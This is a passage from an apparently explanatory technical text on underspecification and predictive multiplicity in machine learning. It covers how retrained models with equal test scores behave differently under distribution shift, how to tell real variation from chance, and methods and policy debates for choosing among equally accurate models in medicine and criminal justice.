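The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, which chance can't explain. The ordinary test has 50,000 photographs. If the models were equally good and made their mistakes independently, a test of that size with an average accuracy of 19.7% would produce a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.197 \times 0.803/50{,}000}$, or 0.18 points. For images with changed brightness, the same calculation gives 0.22 points and the observed deviation was 0.3, so the real differences between models there are small.

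BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on damaged images, but its accuracy still varied between training runs, and on low-contrast images it varied more than ResNet-50's. More data and a bigger model had raised average accuracy without ensuring that each run would produce a similarly robust model.

For ObjectNet, where the spread is modest, D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test, which repeatedly reassigns the mistakes among the models at random to see how much their accuracies would differ by luck alone. Luck would rarely produce a spread as large as the real one on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50, and 0.000 to three decimals for BiT), but it easily could on the ordinary test (p = 0.203 and 0.474). The retrained models were therefore about equally good at the task they had trained for, but differed in how well they recognised objects in odd positions.

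### Retinas and skin

The retinal models mentioned earlier were ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, each fine-tuned with a different seed. Their AUROC varied more on images from the new type of camera than on the standard test (D'Amour et al., p = 0.007).

The new camera supplied only 287 images, while the standard test had 3,712. All else equal, a set that small would make equally good models look about 3.6 times as varied. The researchers tried to allow for this with a standard error for each spread. But a standard error describes how uncertain a measurement is, and doesn't correct for the way a small test set inflates the measured spread. The p-value therefore probably overstates the evidence for a real difference in spread.

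Their comparison of predicted risks is more direct. When a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them should have the disease. The relationship between predicted and actual risk was nearly the same for two of the ten models on each of the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly on the new one. A clinic that used a fixed risk threshold for referrals would therefore refer different patients depending on the seed. The comparison covers only two models, and it is not known how typical they are.

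Results for the skin classifier were mixed. The researchers again fine-tuned ten models, then ran a stratified test by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between models on types II and IV than overall. To check whether the small size of the groups explained this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured how much accuracy varied between models within the resulting random groups.

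| Skin type | Images | Chance of a spread this large in a random group |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 29% |
| III | 2,619 | 54% |
| IV | 798 | 3% |
| V | 109 | 42% |

Only type IV stands out. With four groups, the chance that at least one would reach the 3% level by luck is about 11%, so even this is only weak evidence. D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory. They are still a useful warning against concluding that a pipeline treats a small group of patients arbitrarily just because the model's accuracy for that group varies when it is retrained.

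### A hundred versions of BERT

Developers pretrain BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by having it guess missing words in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it for a particular task. The random seed can affect the result of either stage. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version, with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, which gave 100 predictors per task.

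One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For a contrastive test, the researchers had each predictor compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking", and recorded the difference between the two similarity scores. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A predictor that ignored gender would show no correlation. The 100 predictors had correlations from 0.3 to 0.7, though they all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task.

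In the second task, predictors identified whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work on quite different types of model had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the design. Accuracy was also only weakly correlated with reliance on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second. A developer could therefore have had a less stereotyped predictor without losing accuracy, but could not have identified it from accuracy alone.

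The third task was inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, sentences that share many words usually do follow from each other, so a predictor can score well by counting shared words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "the lawyer thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the lawyer". The HANS stress test consists of examples where such shortcuts fail. The 100 predictors all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, but those scores were almost unrelated to their HANS scores (rank correlation 0.07).

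The ordinary score did, however, help predict how well a model coped with spelling errors, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 on the two versions of the spelling test. But results on most stress tests were only weakly related to each other, so a model that passed one could easily fail another.

The design also separates the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues compare how much the results varied between pretrained copies with how much they varied within each one. From those figures, the pretraining seed accounts for roughly a sixth of the variance on HANS, about 30% for gender in the similarity task and just over half on one of the spelling tests. These estimates are rough because they rest on five pretrained copies, but a team that repeats only the fine-tuning would miss this part of the variation.

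The copies also differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a benchmark that scores models on both choosing sensible words and avoiding stereotypes, their scores varied by 3.35 points. That was more than the difference between the first and sixth models on the public leaderboard in October 2020. Two laboratories comparing their methods by training one model each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

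### Kidney injury and the time of day

The last case is closest to the hospital example. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among hospital patients. Doctors diagnose it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A 2019 model predicted the injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Most patients have their creatinine measured in a routine set of tests in the morning, but patients the staff are worried about may also have it measured at other times, in a smaller set of tests. The timing and choice of tests therefore carry information about what doctors already suspect, as the number of blood tests did for model B.

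D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network (a design for data that arrive in sequence). On held-out data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well a model picks out the few cases of injury without raising false alarms. The researchers then altered the test records by moving everything in a patient's record to a different time of day and by removing all blood tests except a basic set that includes creatinine.

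Performance fell and varied more between versions, especially when the researchers made both changes. They compared two versions that differed only in the seed. One version's risk estimates changed far more than the other's, and the estimates that crossed the alert threshold were mostly for different patients or at different times in the two versions.

A changed prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. Kidney function varies somewhat over the day, and the deleted tests contain real information about a patient's health, as the researchers acknowledge. The held-out scores were also less closely matched than in the other cases. But two runs of the same pipeline had learned to rely on hospital routines to very different degrees, and a hospital with different routines would want to know which model it was getting. Good performance did not require this reliance, since a version trained without the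 time stamp scored just as well.

### How much of the spread is luck?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, raised a serious objection to studies that compare seeds. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. The best seed, which many engineers would keep, scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

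Jordan then split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the single best run didn't beat it at all. The best seeds had happened to suit the pictures they were scored on.

He also derived a way to measure how much the models really differ. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test case $i$ wrong. If a run's mistakes on different cases are independent, its error on $n$ cases varies between runs only as an average of $n$ separate coin tosses would. If some runs are really better, they tend to get many cases right together, and the error varies more than that. The excess estimates the real variance (apart from a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which is close to 1):

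$$\sigma^2_{\text{real}} \approx \text{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, compared with 0.145 expected from coin tosses alone. Since $0.149^2 - 0.145^2 \approx 0.034^2$, the standard deviation of the models' real quality was only about 0.03 points.

For a yes-or-no prediction, a simple formula estimates how much test error varies between equally good models. If the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among patients whom 30% of the runs flag, about 30% need help, the standard deviation of the test error is about $\sqrt{\text{error}/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of test patients. With the hospital's 10,000 patients and 6% error, that is 0.17 percentage points. If the clinic supplied 300 patients and the error there was 20%, it would be 1.8 points, so the team would see about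 ten times as much variation at the clinic even if every version were equally good there.

This objection is fatal to any study that reports only a wide spread on a small stress test. It doesn't defeat the protocol, because Jordan's own results under distribution shift agree with the permutation tests. He trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated the real standard deviation on five test sets:

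| Test set | Real standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, with drawings and other renderings | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The models performed almost identically on familiar photographs but differed five to eight times as much on the three shifted sets, which is the pattern we would expect from underspecification. But two runs would typically differ by only about 0.2 points on ObjectNet and 0.3 on sketches, which few users would notice. Whether the spread matters depends on the stress test, and the 2.4 points on pixelated images should not be taken as typical.

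Jordan's figures also show that a weak correlation in the predictability check is poor evidence that performance on familiar photographs and performance on sketches are unrelated. On the ImageNet test, the observed standard deviation between runs was 0.118 points, but the standard deviation in real quality was only 0.034. The correlation between a run's test score and its real quality is therefore only 0.034/0.118, or 0.29. Even if real quality on familiar photographs perfectly determined performance on sketches, the test score would correlate with sketch performance at no more than 0.29. A weak correlation still means that a team can't use the test score to choose between retrained models.

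The objection doesn't apply to every pipeline. When Jordan fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the observed standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points, but the real one was only 0.21. For the large version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Some of the large version's runs really were worse, even on data like the training data, so it is worthwhile to pick the best run by its score on held-out data. This variation is instability rather than underspecification, because ordinary testing can separate the good runs from the bad.

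### Does accuracy carry over?

Another objection is that held-out accuracy may predict accuracy on unfamiliar data better than these cases suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on both familiar and shifted data. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on axes that stretch the ends of the scale, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

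The line fitted the results of 1,060 models on a new version of CIFAR-10 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, meaning that it accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For satellite pictures taken in later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing region, $R^2$ was 0.984. The fit was looser for photographs of animals from new camera traps, with an $R^2$ of 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

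These results don't necessarily contradict the weak correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues compared different pipelines, whose accuracies ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues mostly compared runs of one pipeline, whose accuracies were nearly the same.

Suppose that shifted accuracy rises by 0.8 points for every point of held-out accuracy, and that individual models land above or below this line with a standard deviation of 1 point. Among different pipelines whose held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the line accounts for variation of 8 points, so

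$$R^2 = \frac{8^2}{8^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.98.$$

Among retrained copies whose held-out accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the same line accounts for only 0.08 points:

$$R^2 = \frac{0.08^2}{0.08^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.006.$$

The same models can therefore support both conclusions. However, Miller and colleagues also found shifts where held-out accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy after the shift, even between different pipelines. Camelyon17, a set of slides from the WILDS collection, tests models on detecting breast cancer in tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the seed wasn't the only cause. Randomly altering the training images, for instance in colour, reduced but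 did not eliminate it.

Random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the pattern, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Their theory partly explains this. They prove, for a simple model of the data, that a straight line appears when the direction of the shift does not depend on the models being compared, and that it can disappear when someone chooses the shift with those models in mind. The small shift in the random-feature example, which tripled one predictor's risk and left another's unchanged, was of the second kind.

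Later papers report more exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases from earlier research that the original researchers often hadn't remarked on. In one, models that do better on the full CIFAR set do worse on a subset of it. In another, BERT models that differ only in their seed score alike on ordinary language-inference tests but very differently on HANS. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to turn the correlation negative.

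Only the BERT case is clear evidence of underspecification. If better held-out scores reliably go with worse performance in use, the likelier problem is structural conflict, because the held-out score still predicts performance, but in the opposite direction. A list of exceptions also doesn't show how common they are. A straight-line relation between held-out scores and performance in use is still a reasonable first guess for photographs, but Camelyon17 is a strong reason to test a medical model at any new hospital that will use it.

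### New tests in 2026

Three studies from 2026 extend the evidence to other kinds of data and other small changes. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would swing the next day. They trained four types of network with three optimisers (the rules for adjusting weights during training) and ran each of the 12 combinations with 13 seeds.

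The difference in average error was not statistically significant in 59 of 66 comparisons between combinations. Because a test can miss a difference that exists, Cortesi and colleagues also asked how many pairs they could show to be equal within a stated margin. On an error of about 0.58, no pairs passed at a margin of 0.001, 31 passed at 0.005, and 45 passed at 0.01. Anyone following D'Amour and colleagues' protocol also has to choose a margin at its second step, and should state it before looking at the stress tests.

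The researchers then removed the seed's influence by giving different optimisers the same starting weights and the same order of data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two resulting models were still 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart in their predictions than repeated runs of either optimiser. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. When an investor used the forecasts to rank shares, models with similar returns for their risk before costs could require very different amounts of trading. (A simple linear formula had a lower average error than any of the networks, so an investor might not want to choose among them at all.)

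In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets. Within each pool, they varied only one source of chance that a seed controls: the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Varying the starting weights often led to fewer near-optimal models, but those models disagreed more about individual cases. Varying the data order or dropout generally produced more near-optimal models, which agreed more. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree.

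Jordan found that the source of randomness hardly matters once training is long enough. In his experiments, multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 eventually led to disagreement on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for a completely different seed. In short training runs, however, the amount of disagreement depended on the source. Auditors can avoid having to choose a source by varying everything the seed controls at once, as ordinary retraining does.

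Researchers can also miss differences between models because of how they measure them. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 types of forecasting network on 11 datasets. Near-optimal models often predicted quite different paths over time, sometimes with changes in opposite directions. Comparing forecasts one time step at a time largely failed to show which models disagreed most about the path. A hospital forecasting its bed numbers for the week may care more about whether they will rise or fall than about the average daily error. Like the study by Miller and colleagues, this one compared different designs, so its results are more about the choice of design than the random seed.

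None of the three repeats the work on language. BERT is far smaller than the chat models of 2026, and its results don't establish how much those models would vary if their developers retrained them.

### How many retrainings an auditor needs

D'Amour and colleagues used 5 to 50 retrained models in most of their neural-network cases. The right number depends on what the auditor wants to learn. The table assumes that results follow a bell curve and uses 95% confidence throughout.

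| Retrainings | True spread, if the measured spread is 1 | Smallest correlation that counts as significant | Share of bad models that could exist if none appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.88 | up to 45% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 0.63 | up to 26% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 0.44 | up to 14% |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.28 | up to 6% |

Ten runs are enough to notice a large spread like the one on pixelated images, but far too few to judge whether the held-out score predicts anything. Even if none of the ten fails badly, a quarter of all runs still might. An auditor needs about 29 runs to have a good chance of seeing a failure that affects one run in ten.

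Adding test cases can help more than retraining more models. At the clinic with 300 patients and a 20% error rate, chance alone gives the measured error rates a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the models' true error rates there have a standard deviation of 1 point, testing 50 retrained models on those 300 patients would detect this variation only about 40% of the time. Testing 10 models on 3,000 patients would detect it about 90% of the time, because the standard deviation from chance would be only 0.6 points.

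Retraining a model ten times takes roughly ten times as much computing as retraining it once. That may take an afternoon for the hospital's model, but it could be infeasible for a large language model. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than pretraining, so a team can pretrain a few copies and fine-tune each one many times, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BERT. They started their retinal and skin models from a single pretrained network, which takes even less computing but leaves the effect of pretraining unknown. An outside auditor also needs the training data and code, which a company that sells a finished model may refuse to share.

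### What a null result leaves untested

If the hospital retrains its model with fifty different seeds and all fifty versions do equally well at the clinic, the hospital has learned that the seed doesn't affect performance there. Another optimiser or network design might still give the same held-out score but different behaviour, as in the share-price forecasts.

The fifty models can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a defect. The auditor therefore has to check both how well the models do on the stress test and how much their results vary.

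The result also applies only to the stress tests that were run. Across Jordan's 1,000 networks, performance on one test set was almost unrelated to performance on another, with an $R^2$ below 0.01 for nine of the ten pairs. The tenth pair, two sets that both contain many sketches, had an $R^2$ of only 0.14. Fifty models that make similar predictions for patients at a new clinic could still make different predictions for children, or for records from a new laboratory system. To choose the next test, the hospital needs someone who knows how its patients and records are likely to change.

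## Choosing among models that score the same

A hospital that has retrained its model fifty times has fifty versions with nearly the same held-out error, but it can use only one set of predictions. If the versions perform differently on its stress tests, the hospital can keep the best one. Often several do about equally well, and the choice among them can determine which patients a nurse visits.

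### Counting conflicting predictions

A Rashomon set contains every model of a given class whose error is within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best model's, or of a reference model's. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of conflict within such a set $\mathcal{R}$. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose prediction would change if the team switched from the reference model $g_0$ to one other model $g$:

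$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{g \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq g_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{g \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq g_0(x_i)].$$

Suppose three models each flag four of ten patients for the nurses' programme, and model A is the reference.

| Patient | Needs help | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
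| 1 | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 3 | Yes | Flag | Flag | – |
| 4 | Yes | – | – | Flag |
| 5 | Yes | – | – | – |
| 6 | No | Flag | – | – |
| 7 | No | – | Flag | – |
| 8 | No | – | – | Flag |
| 9 | No | – | – | – |
| 10 | No | – | – | – |

Each model makes three mistakes, so all three have the same error rate. Model B differs from A on patients 6 and 7, and model C differs from A on patients 3, 4, 6 and 8. Five of the ten patients get a different answer from B or C than from A, so the ambiguity is 50%. The discrepancy is 40%, because switching from A to C changes four of the ten predictions, more than switching to B does. Patient 5 doesn't count towards either measure, because all three models miss her.

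Two models can give different yes-or-no answers only where exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that each have a 6% error rate can therefore disagree about at most 12% of patients, which limits the discrepancy. Ambiguity can be much higher, because each model added to the set may disagree about a patient on whom the earlier models agreed.

A team can usually estimate ambiguity well without finding every model in the Rashomon set. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees on the COMPAS data, which record whether American defendants reoffended. With 500 trees they found an ambiguity of 48%. An algorithm that lists the complete Rashomon set for small trees produced over two million models and an ambiguity of 52%.

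The models do have to vary in the right way. In an artificial dataset where half the cases had labels no better than coin tosses, trees trained on the same sample mostly gave the same answers for those cases, even when Frohnapfel and colleagues varied the trees' settings and seeds. The conflicts appeared once each tree learned from a different random resample of the data, and 200 trees were enough to show most of them. A hospital that changes only the seed will probably underestimate how many patients could have had a different answer. (This experiment accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which few teams would call a tie. A stricter tolerance would give less ambiguity.)

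### Adding a requirement

A team can narrow the choice by adding a requirement besides a good score. The kidney-injury model scored just as well without the time of day, so its developers could have deleted that input to keep the model from relying on it. When a model needs an input but uses it in a strange way, deleting the input would also remove information the model needs.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They used records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Their first model had an AUROC of 0.77, but its predicted survival rose and fell erratically as the cancer became more advanced. Doctors expect survival to stay the same or get worse with each stage, all else being equal.

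The researchers surveyed five clinicians about how an increase in each input should affect survival. They settled on nine inputs, including age, tumour stage and a blood marker called PSA, for which a higher value should never raise predicted survival. They then retrained the model, a combination of many decision trees, to follow these nine rules. Its AUROC was again 0.77.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The rules improved performance only when the training set had 100 or 200 patients, and made no measurable difference in larger sets. The two models gave different predictions for individual patients at every size. When the researchers imposed rules that contradicted the clinicians, performance fell.

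That last result explains why adding the nine rules did not lower the held-out score. If a rule is true of the patients, some near-optimal model should obey it, and the rule removes only the models that don't. A false rule, however, can remove all the good models. If the held-out score drops when a team adds a requirement, the team should therefore ask whether the requirement is wrong or whether they have found a structural conflict.

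Vallon and colleagues tested both models on patients from the same database, so they did not show that the rules make predictions more reliable elsewhere. They showed six clinicians which inputs had driven each model's prediction for 216 patients. The clinicians were more likely to prefer the model with the rules when the two explanations differed more (p = 0.031). Since the rules came from clinicians' expectations, this preference mainly confirms that other clinicians share those expectations.

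### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A requirement can also concern groups of people. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) predicted whether someone leaving prison in Catalonia would return within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi for this since 2009. The researchers used data on 17,542 releases to build simple points systems that could replace RisCanvi.

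They first searched for a points system with the lowest possible error. They then searched the systems within one percentage point of that error for those that treated people most evenly across groups based on age, sex and nationality. For each system, they compared how often it wrongly labelled people in each group as future reoffenders and how often it missed people who did reoffend. The search minimised the largest gap between groups in either rate.

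The search reduced the largest gap to about 5 points for people released in 2019, who were not in the training data. But the ordinary points systems already had average gaps of only 2.5 points in false alarms and 5.9 in missed cases for those people, so there was little to remove. On the training data, the ordinary systems' gap in false alarms was 30 points, so the search looks more useful there.

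Such gaps are hard to measure when a group is small. Women accounted for 655 of the 17,542 releases. If their share was similar in 2019, the test included about 70 women, of whom perhaps half returned to prison. Different outcomes for a handful of them would change the women's error rate by more than the gap the search was meant to reduce. A team that picks the model with the smallest gap from hundreds of candidates therefore needs to check it on new data.

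### Training models to disagree

If the pipeline strongly favours one shortcut, ordinary retraining may never produce the model a team wants. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) therefore train several predictors together and reward them for differing from one another.

Their method needs labelled training data and some unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. All the predictors must fit the labelled data. The loss penalises them when one predictor's answers on the unlabelled data help to predict another's. Another term keeps the share of positive answers plausible, since a predictor could otherwise differ from the others just by answering "yes" in every case.

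The hospital could train several predictors to disagree on data from the clinic across town, where the number of blood tests no longer tracks the severity of heart disease. This could lead one predictor to rely on the diagnosis and another on the number of tests.

The team then has clinicians assess a few clinic patients on whom the predictors disagree, and keeps the predictor that gets more of them right. Assessing patients on whom the predictors agree wouldn't help the team choose. If two predictors disagree about one patient in ten, assessing ten disputed patients is about as useful as assessing a hundred patients picked at random.

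This works only if the rules the team needs to tell apart give different predictions on the unlabelled data. If the clinic also tested every patient with serious heart disease, the predictors would have no natural way to differ and might instead differ in meaningless ways, such as by reacting to combinations of values that no patient has. *Predicting is not Understanding*, which gave the formal account of underspecification mentioned earlier, addresses this by making the models respond to different changes in the input, but only changes that resemble real variation in the data. Its method can then combine the useful features the models find into a single model.

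Neither method decides which predictor is right. That information comes from the extra labels, or from someone who knows which features ought to matter.

### Averaging and reconciling

A team that doesn't want to choose can average the models' predictions. Suppose the hospital's estimates for one patient average 0.55 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it flags anyone above 0.5. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a single run fails to flag her 31% of the time. The average of $M$ independent runs has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{M}$, so an average of ten runs fails to flag her only 6% of the time.

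Her answer now depends much less on the seed. But a patient whose average is 0.51 would still miss out 38% of the time with ten runs. Two small groups of good models can give conflicting predictions, just as two single models can. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, emphasise this problem because cost and speed often limit teams to a few models.

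Averaging models can also make explanations more consistent. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks per dataset on financial data, changing only the starting weights. Explanations for the same prediction often differed between networks with similar scores, and averaging the networks reduced these differences. Plain averaging required many networks, but adding slightly altered copies of each one reduced the number needed.

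In the table of ten patients, a majority vote flags patients 1, 2 and 3. It makes two mistakes instead of three because the models' false alarms fall on different patients, so the vote cancels them. It still misses patient 5, as every model does.

D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging models' predictions can do worse than using a well-chosen single model. In the two-input model from earlier, a run that relied only on $x_1$ had no error in use, while one that relied only on $x_2$ had an error of 2. Averaging their predictions gives an error of 0.5. This is lower than the average of the two errors, which is 1, so averaging is sensible for a team that can't tell the runs apart. A team that knows $x_1$ is the input that matters should use only the first run.

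Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, compared these options on data like the training data. For each of four datasets, they kept the 25 best models from a pool that included logistic regressions, forests of decision trees and neural networks. They also tested a way of making the models agree, which they call pairwise reconciliation.

The method takes two models that disagree a lot and finds the held-out cases where one gives clearly higher estimates than the other. It checks which model was further from the truth on those cases and corrects that one. Suppose model A gives a group of patients an average risk of 60% and model B gives them 30%, while 35% turn out to need help and the average across all the models is 40%. Model A is further off, so the method lowers its estimates. If the method gives equal weight to the outcomes and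 to the average of all the models, A's average falls to 37.5%, the midpoint of 35% and 40%. The method applies the same shift to new patients about whom the two models disagree in the same way, then goes on to the next pair.

The first three columns of results show the change in accuracy compared with simple averaging. The last shows the change in how often two models' estimates differ by more than 5 percentage points.

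| Task | Best single model | Random model for each person | Reconciliation | Disagreement after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | +0.37% | −0.95% | +0.28% | −99.7% |
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | +0.43% | −3.29% | −0.73% | −99.8% |
| Predicting who moves home | −0.06% | −1.17% | +0.99% | −90.5% |
| Predicting commuting time | +2.61% | −4.16% | +2.58% | −96.1% |

The single model with the best accuracy on separate validation data beat the average in three of the four tasks. Choosing a random model for each person was worst in all four. Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little loss of accuracy, and it improved accuracy in three tasks.

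The fall in disagreement is less impressive than the accuracy figures because every correction partly pulls a model towards the others. Haghighat and colleagues note that reconciliation can't correct a bias that all the models share, so they also tried adjusting each model's estimates towards the outcomes of similar people. This adjustment made predictions fit those outcomes better, but it reduced accuracy when used alone. A second team with a different pool of 25 models might also reach a different consensus, so a person near the threshold could get a different answer from each team.

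### Sending disputed cases to a person

Disagreement among models can also help identify which predictions a person should check. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT many times to recognise paraphrases and kept 100 models whose error was within 3 percentage points of the best. They scored each case by how far the models' average prediction was from 50%, minus a penalty if small changes to the input shifted the individual models' predictions. They sent cases with low scores to a reviewer and assumed the reviewer was always right.

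With a single model, about 40% of its wrong predictions escaped review. With an average of three models, the figure was about 25%, and with all 100 it was about 15%. Ten models were enough for most of the improvement. The larger groups also sent more correct predictions to the reviewer, so a hospital would have to weigh the extra work against the additional mistakes caught.

The 15% that were still missed with 100 models are cases like patient 5, where the models agree on a wrong answer, so reviewers who see only disputed cases will never see them.

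Frohnapfel and colleagues propose using disagreement in this way under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and education, to document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". An accuracy figure usually describes a whole dataset, so they suggest reporting a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models with nearly equal scores that disagree with the majority about that person. The ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Two of three models flag Patient 3, so that patient's conflict ratio is 0.33.

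A developer would supply a small number of alternative models with its product. An employer, for example, could then calculate the ratio for each new applicant and refer the most disputed cases to staff. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act requires of organisations using such systems.

Their legal argument is open to challenge because the phrase in the Act continues "or groups of persons", so a developer could claim to comply by reporting accuracy for each group. The ratio also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so Patient 5 would have a perfect ratio of 0 although every model is wrong about her. The ratio would still give an employer useful information that an overall accuracy figure leaves out. The technical standards for how developers must measure performance were unfinished when the proposal appeared, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk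 duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Arbitrary treatment or a free choice

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe both a danger and an opportunity in having several equally accurate models. If one model refuses someone a loan and an equally accurate one would have approved it, the bank can't justify the refusal by citing the model's accuracy. Nor can it defend a discriminatory model on grounds of accuracy if an equally accurate model discriminates less. The bank can choose the fairer model without losing accuracy, and arguably has a duty to look for it.

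In *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) present the choice among similarly good models as an opportunity. When outcomes are noisy, many models tend to do about equally well, and some are likely to be simple enough for people to read and check. Experts can then choose a simple or fair model, or one that fits what they know, without losing accuracy. Rudin also worked on the reconciliation study, which treats conflicting predictions as a threat to trust, so the two positions are compatible. They differ on what a team still owes the person affected once it has chosen a good model.

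When models that score the same would decide some people's cases differently, one view is that the institution choosing among them owes those people nothing special. Any rule with a threshold has borderline cases, and a published points system at least treats everyone by the same rule. The other view is that a person's freedom or income shouldn't depend on a choice nobody can give a reason for. How much this matters depends partly on how many people are affected, and the evidence on that varies widely.

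In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo compared 78 points systems with similar error and similar gaps between groups. Two systems picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time. Nearly 70% of people got the same answer from all 78, so the ambiguity was about 30%, against roughly 50% for the small trees on the COMPAS data. Agreement was also far above the worst case. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about someone, $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person, and total disagreement is highest when the errors are spread evenly across people. With 78 models and an error of 35%, about that of the ordinary points systems, two models picked at random could agree as little as 54% of the time.

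The systems gave quite different numbers of points to the same facts, yet most of their disagreements were about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest their extra requirements may have helped, since every system had to be fairly even between groups and could never lower someone's risk score for an unfavourable fact. But all 78 systems learned from the same training data, so 30% may be an underestimate, given what Frohnapfel and colleagues found about resampling.

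For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the systems produces. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table compares the error rates of this policy and a typical points system for the 1,881 people released in 2019.

| | Ordinary points system | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled as future reoffenders | about 570 | about 370 |
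| Reoffenders missed | about 90 | about 170 |
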